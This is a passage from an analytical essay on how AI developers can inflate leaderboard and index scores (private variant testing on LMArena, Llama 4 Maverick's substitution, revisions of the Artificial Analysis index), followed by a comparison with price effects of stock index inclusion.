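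Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and the revised paper gives them as roughly 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary. LMArena is right that the gap is only noise, but a developer that enters two copies and publishes the better score will still report a higher score, on average, than if it had entered one.

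The two sides give fairly similar estimates of this effect. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points. Singh and colleagues got 17.7, but they approximated $c_N$ as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is too high unless $N$ is very large. With their noise estimate and the exact $c_N$, the gain is 14.

LMArena also argued that the gain disappears as new users vote. This is true, but how fast it happens depends on what the operator does with the old votes. If $n$ private votes stay in the total and $m$ fresh ones join them, the gain shrinks to roughly

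$$c_N\,\sigma\,\frac{n}{n+m}$$

A developer that tested 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each and kept the highest scorer would gain 13 points by chance. After 2,000 new votes, it would still have about 8 of those points. If the leaderboard operator counted only the new votes, the developer would keep none of them.

### When the variants differ in quality

Developers rarely test identical copies. Their variants differ in training data, settings or style, so some are better than others. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, the expected best score is

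$$\mu + c_N\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma^2}$$

and a share $\sigma_q^2/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma^2)$ of the gain is real. Singh and colleagues give an example with 50 variants, 3,000 votes each and $\sigma_q = 20$. The exact formula puts the best score 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of these points are real, because the chosen variant is one that voters prefer, and only 4 are luck.

The gain from choosing the best-scoring variant never vanishes, however many votes come in, because the part that remains is a real difference between that variant and the average one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the whole gain as bias. LMArena argued in its reply that the remaining part is a real difference, and added that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

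There are two good responses to this argument. Voters' preferences only partly measure quality, so a developer may be selecting for a pleasing style. The comparison is also unfair if only some developers can choose this way. In one of the paper's simulations, a developer whose average model is weaker outranks a rival because it tests several variants, while the rival submits one without knowing which of its candidates voters would like best.

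How much developers gain in practice depends on $\sigma_q$, which outsiders can't observe. The paper's first version included a simulation with a gain of about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique, objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve without using the Bradley-Terry model, and that the result depended entirely on the chosen variance. The revised version simulates battles and finds a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although its summary still mentions 100 points for 10 variants. A gain of 50 points requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the result still depends on an assumption about how much variants differ.

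The only real measurement comes from two variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects more than luck. However, Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what they observed, so the pair is a poor guide to the typical difference.

### Llama 4 Maverick

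Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025 involved a different problem, because the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta offered for download. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants and then made one model public, in second place. That entry was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules.

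The word "Experimental" in the name was some warning, but readers couldn't tell from it that Meta had tuned the model for the kind of votes the leaderboard collects. More votes would have made the customized model's score more precise, but they would not have measured the model people could download.

### What the rules say now

LMArena first responded publicly to the audit by saying, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly". Willison objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that a developer can still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. He asked for a footnote beside each top model listing how many variants its developer had tested and their scores.

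The longer reply also rejected the charge of favoritism. LMArena wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere had never entered private variants before and did so to measure the benefits. They found no private variants from academic labs and took this as a sign that only some developers knew of the option. LMArena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, so the old wording was probably unclear.

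Arena's current leaderboard rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow a developer to privately test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Unless the developer withdraws a variant first, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for it and privately shares the results and conversation data with the developer. The rules don't require anyone to publish how many variants were tested or how the losing ones scored. A developer can't stop the test of a model that is already public, and Arena publishes that model's score when the test ends.

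Arena has made other changes that address parts of the criticism. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 it has tagged a model that developers tested anonymously as "preliminary" after release until the model has enough fresh votes. In its reply to the audit, LMArena had planned to use a tag only when more than 10 variants were tested in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify the number of votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and, since July 2025, has given less weight to battles between models that appear often.

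The rules also cover the substitution seen in the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

Readers can now expect the ranked model to be the one they can use, and they can see when its score may still partly reflect luck in private tests. They still can't tell whether the developer chose it from two candidates or thirty.

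### Effort, tools and fallback models

A developer can also create variants without training anything, by changing the settings of a single model. Users of most leading models can choose a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Arena's changelog shows Claude Opus 5.5 entering the web development leaderboard at maximum effort, the text leaderboard at high effort and the search leaderboard at medium effort, all within three weeks. The model's ranks on these leaderboards therefore reflect different settings. The labels include the setting, but the changelog doesn't record who chose it or whether anyone tried others first.

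Tools matter in the same way. Some OpenAI models on Arena's coding leaderboard are labelled "codex-harness", which means they ran inside OpenAI's own coding software. Another choice is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The 30 April 2026 version of the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed developers to choose this prompt for public models, but the current text omits that permission.

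A leaderboard entry listed as one model can combine several. Suppose the first model declines to answer 10% of a component's questions, and a fallback model answers 60% of those correctly. The component score rises by 6 points, which adds 0.6 points to the index if the component's weight is 10%. Users who get the same combination also get this improvement, but the score overstates how well the first model performs alone.

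Indices have a further weakness here, because a developer may be able to choose a different setting or run for each component. Suppose an index has $m$ equally weighted components, each with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and the developer has $N$ equally good variants. If it must choose one variant for the whole index, much of the noise averages out, and the expected gain is

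$$\frac{c_N\,\sigma_c}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If a developer can take the best result on each component separately, the gain is $c_N\,\sigma_c$. With nine components, ten variants and noise of 2 points per component, that is 3.1 index points, compared with 1.0 if the developer must choose one variant for all components. The leaderboard's operator can prevent this by requiring the same model and settings on every component, or by running all the components itself at settings fixed in advance.

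### The benchmarks a developer leaves out

Developers who publish their own results also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores varies from benchmark to benchmark with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and reports the 10 on which its model compares best, it will report an average lead of about 3.8 points, even if every score is correct.

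It is hard to tell how often developers report scores selectively. The developer-reported scores in Lin and Lin's study cover only about a tenth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but a score may be missing simply because the benchmark is newer than the model, tests something the model can't do, or costs too much to run. To detect selective reporting, someone would have to run the missing tests and check whether the results are worse than the reported scores would predict.

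An index fitted to incomplete scores, like Epoch AI's, can't correct for a developer that hides results because they were disappointing.

### Caps, publication and registration

The simplest remedy in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is to limit each developer's private variants, for example to three at a time. With 3,000 votes per variant, choosing the best of three equally good variants gains about 5 points, compared with 13 for the best of 27. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds, so a cap per launch, which the paper also suggests, would be stricter. The operator would have to apply the cap to the whole company, because outsiders can't check whether two anonymous models belong to the same product line.

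Singh and colleagues also want Arena to ban withdrawals and publish every score permanently. Developers could still choose among their variants, but readers could correct for luck in the winning score. Suppose 27 variants average 1400, their scores have a standard deviation of 10, and noise alone has a standard deviation of 6.3. Noise then makes up about 40 of the total variance of 100, so roughly 60% of any variant's lead over the average is real. A winner that scored 1420 should have a true score closer to 1412. Readers need the losing scores as well as the number of variants to make this correction, so a cap on variants alone wouldn't make it possible.

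Publishing the losing scores exposes prototypes that developers never meant to sell. Some developers would probably test less on the leaderboard and more in private with AI judges, where they could still select for what voters like but no longer benefit from luck in the votes. If luck is the main concern, the operator could instead keep the losing scores secret and rate each released model only on votes cast after its release. Arena has done something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward. This approach delays a reliable score and doesn't address unequal access to private tests and data.

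If developers registered their tests in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, any missing result would be visible. Each developer would declare which model variants it will test, on which benchmarks, at which reasoning effort and with which tools. A leaderboard operator that runs the tests itself can enforce this by refusing unregistered entries. When developers run public benchmarks on their own computers, registration would depend on their honesty, because they could run the tests first and register only the ones that went well.

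## What happens when an index is revised?

Training a model for a particular test can raise its score on an index only while the test counts towards it. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index went through nine versions in 2026, and by the end of October none of the ten tests it contained in January remained in its original form. Each revision changed what developers could gain from exploiting the rules and let outsiders check whether high scores had depended on the old tests.

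### From version 4.0 to version 5.0

The table shows the main revisions and the reasons Artificial Analysis gave for them. The information comes from its version history, its announcements and, for January, a VentureBeat report. A test is *saturated* when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them.

| Version | Entered | Left | Stated reason | Top of the index afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
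| 4.0 (January) | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | More room for scores to rise | GPT-5.2, at about 50 |
| 4.1 (16 June) | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking (customer support at a bank) | Older versions of these three, IFBench (following instructions) | More work by agents; IFBench saturated | Claude Fable 5 (60), Claude Opus 4.8 (56), GPT-5.5 (55) |
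| 4.1.1 (6 August) | New grading models, corrected τ³-Banking | Nothing | More reliable grading | Claude Opus 5 (63) |
| 4.2 (4 September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | More realistic tasks, less gaming; GPQA saturated | Claude Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra |
| 4.3 (7 September) | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | More realistic tasks, less gaming and saturation | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53), Claude Opus 5 (51) |
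| 5.0 (27 October) | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, new versions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), the original HLE | Tasks closer to real use, most of the weight on private data | Claude Opus 5.5 (58), GPT-6 Astra (57), GPT-6.1 Sol (55) |

The January revision cut the top score from 73 to about 50 and reordered the top three models. Under version 3.0, Aigazine reported, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shared first place at 73, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. Under version 4.0, GPT-5.2 led, Opus 4.5 came second and Gemini 3 Pro third.

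Changing only the graders can also move a score noticeably. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the graders of three components and updated τ³-Banking. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis puts the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%.

Even changing the weight of an existing component can change which behavior scores best. In version 4.0, accuracy and the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat. With equal weights, a model that doesn't know 60% of the answers should guess only when its chance of being right is above 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%. The June revision made accuracy count twice as much as the hallucination rate, which lowered the threshold to about 45%. A model trained to suit January's weights would therefore decline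 to answer too often under the new ones.

### Four days in September

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much revising an index can help a single model. In Artificial Analysis' first assessment, quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra performed about as well on the index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 4 points ahead under version 4.2 and 6 points ahead under version 4.3. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates Astra's evaluation to 3 September, version 4.2 to 4 September and version 4.3 to 7 September.

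The two components added in version 4.2 account for roughly 1.1 of the first 4 points. Astra led by about 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase, worth 0.6 index points at today's conversion, and by 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf, worth 0.5. New weights on existing components added about 0.7, because AA-Omniscience, where Astra had improved a lot, now counted for more, and GDPval-AA, where it had got worse, counted for half as much. The remaining gain must come from the other weight changes, the removal of GPQA Diamond, and rounding.

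Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had spent months preparing version 5 and had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through recent launches. It decided on an interim revision because frontier models were improving so quickly. OpenAI benefited from the timing, but there is no evidence that it influenced or anticipated the date.

### What a launch date can be worth

A developer whose model trails a rival can gain by launching before a saturated component leaves. Suppose the component has weight $v$, the model leads the rival by $g$ points on it (a negative number if it trails) and by $L$ points on the rest of the index. If the remaining components then expand in proportion, the old rules are worth

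$$v\,(g - L)$$

more index points to the developer than the new ones. A model that is level with the rival on the saturated test and 10 points behind on everything else gains 0.6 points if the test's weight is 6%, which was GPQA Diamond's weight before it left. Three tests left in January. If they carried 30% of the weight together, the same model would have gained 3 points by launching before the change. The rival has the opposite incentive, since its lead grows when the saturated tests disappear.

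Developers can also prepare for tests that haven't joined the index yet. A paper on τ³-Banking appeared in March, and the test joined the index in June with a weight of 14%. A developer that started practising on the test's 97 public tasks in March would have had a three-month head start, and a 10-point gain on the test would have added 1.4 points to its index score. But the test's weight fell to 5% on 4 September and it left the index three days later, so training for it could raise an index score for only 12 weeks.

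Developers had less time to prepare for GDP.pdf, since its paper came out in July and it joined the index in September. AutomationBench's paper appeared in April, five months before the test joined, but Artificial Analysis uses 657 unpublished tasks from it, so developers could practise only the format. In every case, they also had to guess which of many new benchmarks the operator would choose. The safest guess is probably a new version of a component already in the index.

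AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs, so a model's rating can shift as new models arrive. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the index when a model joins. A model that joins with a rating 40 points too high keeps an extra 0.3 index points unless the firm updates the frozen values, as it did once for GDPval-AA under version 4.0. A developer whose model's documents score well with the current AI judges also has a reason to enter before the judging panel changes, as it did in September.

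There is no documented case of a developer timing a release to a revision of this index. Claude Fable 5 came out a week before version 4.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had evaluated the model before its release. An early evaluation could give a developer the information it needs to choose a release date. But model launches are so frequent that some will fall close to a revision by chance. The date made little difference to the ranking, because Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points before the revision and by 5 points after it.

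### How long a lead lasts

Artificial Analysis rescores models when it revises the index, so a well-timed launch helps only until the next revision. Even a few weeks' advantage can cover most of a model's time in first place. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months.

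Some leads have been far shorter. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived on 31 March 2025 and o3 overtook it on 16 April. Gemini 3 Pro's lead lasted at most 23 days, from its release on 18 November 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro's release on 11 December. If a model like Gemini 3 Pro had launched three weeks before an unfavorable revision, it would have spent nearly all its time in the lead under the old rules.

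These leads are less certain than the dates suggest. Epoch AI's estimates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro are 153.4 and 154.7, and their error ranges overlap almost entirely. Epoch AI also calculated the early leads in retrospect, so nobody could have advertised them at the time. The lead has also changed quickly on the Artificial Analysis index, where four Anthropic models took first place between June and October 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with one of them in September.

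### Using a revision to look for narrow training

If a developer has trained a model narrowly for the tests in an index, replacing those tests should lower that model's score more than its rivals' scores. Seven models can be compared before and after the June revision. The earlier scores date from early June and come from the announcement of Fable 5 and from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, which copied the published ranking. The later scores come from Artificial Analysis.

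| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change (rounded) | Rank among these seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −5 | 1st, then 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 | 2nd, then 2nd |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 | 3rd, then 3rd |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 | 4th, then 4th |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 | 5th, then joint 5th |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 | 6th, then 7th |
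| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 | 7th, then joint 5th |

The ranks hardly changed, but the gaps between the models' scores did. Three models lost about 5 points each, while Gemini, MiniMax M3 and MiMo lost 11 or 12. Narrow training for the old tests would produce this pattern, but so would a shift towards long tasks if some models were worse at them. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 1.6 minutes per task on average, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Opus 4.8. A model that stops early will probably lose more when tasks get longer, whatever its developer trained it on.

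In August, under version 4.1.1, Opus 5 scored 63, and Willison (2026) reported 53 for an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro and 52 for GPT-5.6 Luna. After the September revisions, under version 4.3, they scored 51, 36 and 38 respectively, according to Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek lost 17 points, Luna 14 and Opus 12. DeepSeek fell behind Luna, but the two had been only a point apart, so the change in rank means little. DeepSeek's larger loss is more interesting, but with only three models, it could easily reflect a weakness at the kinds of work that the new tests added.

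The tests added in January measured hallucination, which the old ones had not, and this explains part of Gemini 3 Pro's fall from joint first to third. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 43% and 58% for Opus 4.5. Under version 4.0's weights, Gemini gained about 0.7 index points on Opus for accuracy and lost 1.9 for hallucination, a net loss of 1.2. Gemini could have lost these points even if it had no special training for the old tests.

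Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the same models at several levels of reasoning effort. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and maximum effort grew from 20 points under version 4.3 to 29 under version 5.0. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it grew from 10 points to 20. The new tests spread scores out more, and narrow training can't easily explain this, because a model has the same training at every effort level.

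Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the biggest fall in the October revision, from at least 42 under version 4.3 to 32 under version 5.0. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, so the gap between them grew from at most 11 points to 25. If the new tests doubled every gap, as they did for GPT-6.1 Sol's effort settings, 11 points would become 22, so most of the increase could come from the wider spread. But harder tests need not affect every gap equally, and GLM-5.3 may also have been weaker at the scientific work that now makes up a quarter of the index.

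Comparing scores on single components can be more informative than comparing overall ranks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra scored 63%. Both tests consist of command-line tasks, so the drop could mean that Moonshot trained heavily for the older benchmark. A simpler explanation is that Kimi may know less science, since it also scored only 37% on the expert questions of HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

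A revision that changes the questions but keeps the format is closer to a controlled experiment. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience in October, models' net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. They may have learned the public questions, which the update removed. But the update also removed saturated questions and corrected faulty ones, so Artificial Analysis would need to publish separate results for each change to show what caused the larger falls.

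### Frequent revision against comparability

Frequent revision makes narrow training less worthwhile because a test may not stay in the index for long. τ³-Banking stayed for 12 weeks. But frequent revision makes scores from different months hard to compare. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 53.8 in early June, 42 in the middle of the month and 26 in September. A reader who saw only those numbers would conclude that the model had become much worse. Raschka, who shows the scores in an online gallery of models, therefore checks the index version and records the date whenever he updates them.

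An operator can separate the two purposes by publishing both a current ranking and a long-term scale. In October Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index, which puts models released years apart on one scale. Like Epoch AI's index, it uses item response theory. The blogger datamager built a similar index and compares it to the SAT, an American college entrance exam whose scores stay comparable even though the questions change every year.

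A scale that covers both old and new tests uses the scores of models that were run on both to estimate how much harder the new tests are. If developers trained those models narrowly for the old tests, the models will score lower on the new ones even when the two sets are equally hard. The scale will then overstate the difficulty of the new tests and give later models too much credit for doing well on them.

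Good replacement tests are also scarce. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that raising scores is expensive, but that developers' method for doing so is much clearer than any method for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. An operator that revises its index every month may have to accept tests with more errors, then revise again to correct them.

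The choice of revision date can also introduce bias. If an operator revises its index only when the ranking looks wrong, the index will drift towards what people already believed about the models. Artificial Analysis had planned its September changes in advance, but readers can't check how much the reaction to a particular launch affected the date. A fixed calendar would remove this doubt, but developers could then time their launches around it.

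## What do stock indices show about predictable rules?

For decades, operators of stock indices have had to choose between a fixed calendar and their own judgment. A stock index tracks the combined value of a list of companies, and its operator publishes rules for joining the list. A committee chooses which qualifying companies join the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The operator of the Russell indices ranks companies by size on a known day each year and follows the ranking. Under either system, traders try to predict which companies will join, and the price of a joining stock shows how much a correct prediction was worth. AI leaderboards have no comparable price record.

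### Why index funds have to buy

An index fund promises its investors the return of an index, so it holds the same stocks in the same proportions. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares at about the same time, whatever they cost. Buying a week earlier or later risks a return that differs from the index's.

Suppose index funds hold 7% of every company in an index, and a company with 200 million shares, priced at $100 each, is about to join. The funds need to buy 14 million shares, worth $1.4 billion. A trader who learns of the change a few days earlier can buy at $100 and sell to the funds at, say, $105, and the funds' investors pay the difference. But as other traders compete for the same profit, the price rises earlier and leaves less for each of them.

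Until October 1989, S&P announced changes to its index on the day they took effect, according to Cooper and Woglom's *The S&P 500 Effect*. It then began announcing them in advance so that index funds' orders would not all reach the market without warning. The notice gave the funds time to find sellers, but it also gave traders time to bid up the prices of stocks being added before the funds bought them.

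### What joining has been worth

Greenwood and Sammon (2025), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, measured how the prices of stocks changed when they joined or left the S&P 500 between 1980 and 2020. Their main sample of 694 additions and 267 deletions excludes companies for which a merger or a recent listing could have distorted the result. For each stock they calculated an *abnormal return*, which is the stock's return minus the return of the index. They measured it from one trading day before S&P announced the change to one trading day after the stock joined or left, usually about a week later.

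| Period | Average abnormal return on joining | Average abnormal return on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | 7.4% | −16.1% |
| 2000s | 5.2% | −12.4% |
| 2010–2020 | under 1% | 0.1% |

The gain in the last period is too small to distinguish from zero, even though the forced buying kept growing. Funds that track the index bought about 0.03% of a typical new member's shares in 1985 and 7.5% in 2020. More buying should push the price up further, and until the 1990s it did.

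### Why the gain shrank

Greenwood and Sammon write the price change as

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} = M \times D$$

where $D$ is the percentage of a company's shares that index funds buy, minus what other index funds sell at the same time, and $M$ is the percentage by which the price rises for each 1% of the shares. If the gain shrinks, either $D$ or $M$ must have fallen.

Part of the answer is that $D$ is smaller than it looks. Many new members come from the S&P MidCap 400, a sister index of medium-sized companies. When a company moves up, funds that track the MidCap have to sell its shares while funds that track the S&P 500 have to buy them. Between 2010 and 2020, the net demand for such a stock averaged only 0.3% of its shares, compared with 5.6% for a stock that joined from outside, and its returns were correspondingly lower.

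| Period | Joined from outside | Moved up from the MidCap 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| 2000–2009 | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| 2010–2020 | 5.4% | −1.8% |

The average of under 1% therefore combines a gain for some stocks with a loss for others. Greenwood and Sammon attribute the 5.4% to Tesla, whose shares beat the index by 53% between the announcement in November 2020 that it would join and its entry a month later. But the 5.4% is an average over about 56 stocks that joined from outside, so Tesla can account for only about one percentage point, and the average without it would still be roughly 4.5%. The gain for companies that join from outside has about halved since the late 1990s, and "disappearing" describes only the average of all additions.

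*Negative returns on addition to the S&P 500 index* (Vijh and Wang, 2022) found that the 74 stocks that moved up from the MidCap to the S&P 500 between 2016 and 2020 lost an average of 2.48% over the three days around the announcement. The loss is odd because the S&P 500's funds buy slightly more of these stocks than the MidCap's funds sell. Vijh and Wang suggest that investors other than index funds explain it. At the end of 2020, institutions of all kinds held 86.0% of the average MidCap stock and 78.9% of the average S&P 500 stock, so a promoted company could expect some of its large shareholders to sell.

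The bigger change is in $M$. In the late 1990s, net buying of 1% of a company's shares came with a price rise of 6.75%, compared with 0.37% in 2010–2020. For stocks from outside alone, the average gain divided by the average demand also fell, from about 8 in the late 1990s to about 1 in the last period, so the drop isn't just a result of more companies moving up from the MidCap.

Shares became cheaper to trade, which helped. The typical gap between buying and selling prices shrank from 0.60% to 0.06%, but most of that happened before 2006, too early to explain why the gain disappeared in the 2010s. Greenwood and Sammon put more weight on how investors prepared for index changes. Banks set up specialised trading desks, and the fund manager BlackRock now employs more than 60 people in index research. Other large investors also learned to be ready to sell. In 2020, when index trackers bought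 7.5% of a typical new member's shares, the total held by institutions rose by only 0.65%, so most of the shares came from other institutions.

It is harder to tell whether traders have learned to predict the committee's choices. If they had, prices should rise before the announcement instead of after it. In the 100 trading days before an announcement, joining stocks beat the index by 9.6% in the 1990s and 18.7% in the 2010s. This could reflect early buying, but the committee tends to pick companies that have grown, so the rise may instead be why the stocks were added. In the last 20 days, when early buying should be most visible, the figure rose only from 1.5% to 2.4% between the two decades.

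Size predicts the committee's choices better than it used to, but still poorly. In the decade to 2020, new members ranked on average about 50th by size among the stocks outside the index. Greenwood and Sammon conclude that predictability played a small part in the decline, and that stocks moving between indices and a greater supply of ready sellers explain most of it. When they measure from 20 days before the announcement, to include any early buying, $M$ falls about sevenfold instead of eighteenfold. The gain fell by 6.6 percentage points between the 1990s and the 2010s, and changes in the characteristics of joining companies, such as size and share volatility, account for about one of those points.

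### Does the price fall back?

If a stock rises only because funds have to buy it, the price should drop again once they have finished. If joining is good news about the company, the rise should last. Cooper and Woglom put both possibilities into one equation for the rise on announcement:

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} = v + h\lambda$$

Here $v$ is a lasting change in the stock's value, $\lambda$ is the fraction of its tradable shares that index funds take off the market, and $h$ measures how hard it is for investors to find a substitute for the stock. After the funds have bought, only $v$ should remain, or perhaps a little less, because a stock with fewer tradable shares has a more volatile price and investors pay less for a riskier stock.

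They tested this on 303 additions between 1978 and 1998. In the most recent years of their sample, almost all of the initial price rise reversed within about 60 trading days. They also cite earlier work by Malkiel and Radisich, who found that the reversal grew the longer they followed the stocks and concluded that joining the index had no permanent effect on the price.

Greenwood and Sammon found a smaller reversal in a 2022 draft. In the early 1990s the average gain peaked at 7.5% six days after the announcement, fell to 6% by day 15 and stayed there for months. In the 2000s it fell from 4.1% to 2% within 29 days. By these figures, a fifth to a half of the gain was temporary. Such estimates are imprecise because over 60 or 100 days a company's own news moves its price far more than index membership does. Still, in all of this work, at least part of the rise had nothing to do with the company's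 prospects.

### Russell's mechanical ranking

Anyone with a list of market values can work out most of the changes to the Russell indices. Each May the operator, FTSE Russell, ranks American companies by market value. The largest 1,000 form the Russell 1000 and the next 2,000 form the Russell 2000. The new lists take effect in late June, so traders have several weeks between the ranking and the day the funds that track the indices must buy.

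For companies that were new to both indices, Greenwood and Sammon measured the return from the day before the ranking to the day after the lists took effect. Stocks that joined the Russell 2000 beat the market by 2.2% in the 1990s, 8.3% in the 2000s and 3.1% in the 2010s. For the Russell 1000, the figures were 1.0%, 17.0% and 8.5%.

This is the same rise and fall as in the S&P 500, although the Russell rules were easy to predict throughout. It supports the view that ready sellers, rather than better predictions, reduced the gains. The support is weak because none of these declines from the 2000s to the 2010s is statistically significant on its own, and much of the peak comes from the year 2000, when the average gain was above 30% for both indices.

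Index funds bear a cost that their published results don't show. Suppose new members make up 4% of a fund's holdings (an invented figure) and their prices rise by 3% between the ranking and the day the fund buys. If that rise later reverses in full, the fund's investors lose 0.12% of their money, or $60 million in a $50 billion fund. If only half of it reverses, they lose half as much. The index adds the new stocks at the same inflated prices, so the fund still matches its index and appears to have lost nothing.

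Near a sharp cutoff, a slightly lower rank can also raise a company's share price. Vijh and Wang summarise a 2015 study by Chang, Hong and Liskovich of companies close to rank 1,000. Companies that dropped just far enough to enter the Russell 2000 outperformed those that narrowly stayed in the Russell 1000 by 5.0% over the following month. Those that rose just far enough to leave the Russell 2000 underperformed by 5.4% compared with those that narrowly stayed in it. This happened because more money follows the largest stocks of the Russell 2000 than the smallest of the Russell 1000.

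Since 2007 FTSE Russell has used a buffer band around rank 1,000. A company changes index only if the stocks between it and that rank together make up more than 2.5% of the value of a broader index, the Russell 3000E. A company that drifts from 995th to 1,005th and back stays in the same index, so the funds don't have to trade it twice.

The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, has a similar buffer. According to Nasdaq's change log (2026), the 75 largest companies enter at the annual update, while existing members can stay if they rank in the top 100, or in some cases the top 125. A company ranked 90th therefore stays in if it is already a member, but otherwise joins only if a place is left over.

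A buffer reduces the number of forced trades that others can anticipate, because small random movements no longer change which index a company belongs to. But a company at the edge of the band still has as much to gain from moving a few places as a company at rank 1,000 had before the buffer, and current members have an advantage over outsiders of the same size. The returns that Greenwood and Sammon report can't show whether Russell's band worked, because they cover companies that came from outside both indices, not companies that switched between them.

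### Buying ratings from the index's owner

More companies meet the S&P 500's criteria than there are places to fill, so its committee can choose among them. This makes the committee's decisions harder for traders to predict, but it also gives companies a reason to try to influence them. S&P Global, which owns the index operator, also sells credit ratings, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts.

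Li, Liu and Wei (2022), in *Is Stock Index Membership for Sale?*, found that buying S&P's ratings appeared to raise a company's chances of entering the index, while buying ratings from its competitor Moody's did not. Companies also bought more S&P ratings when places in the index opened up. vLex's *Is stock index membership for sale?* (2021) reported that this was especially true of companies near the boundary, ranked between 300th and 700th by size.

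S&P called the paper "flawed" and said it runs the two businesses independently, according to Pinoy Variant's *Academics cast harsh light on composition of S&P index* (2021). Separate businesses would make direct influence less likely, but outsiders can't observe how the committee reaches its decisions, so the formal structure doesn't settle the dispute.

Another explanation is that growing companies borrow more, need ratings to borrow, and also grow into the index. The comparison with Moody's is good evidence against this, because a growing company would have reason to buy ratings from both agencies. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that managers who already expect their company to be a strong candidate might buy an S&P rating just in case it helps. Rated companies would then enter the index more often even if the committee ignored ratings.

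Li and colleagues also studied a 2002 change to the membership rules and again found that companies bought more S&P ratings when places opened. This is useful evidence about what companies believe, but weaker evidence about whether the committee rewards them for buying ratings.

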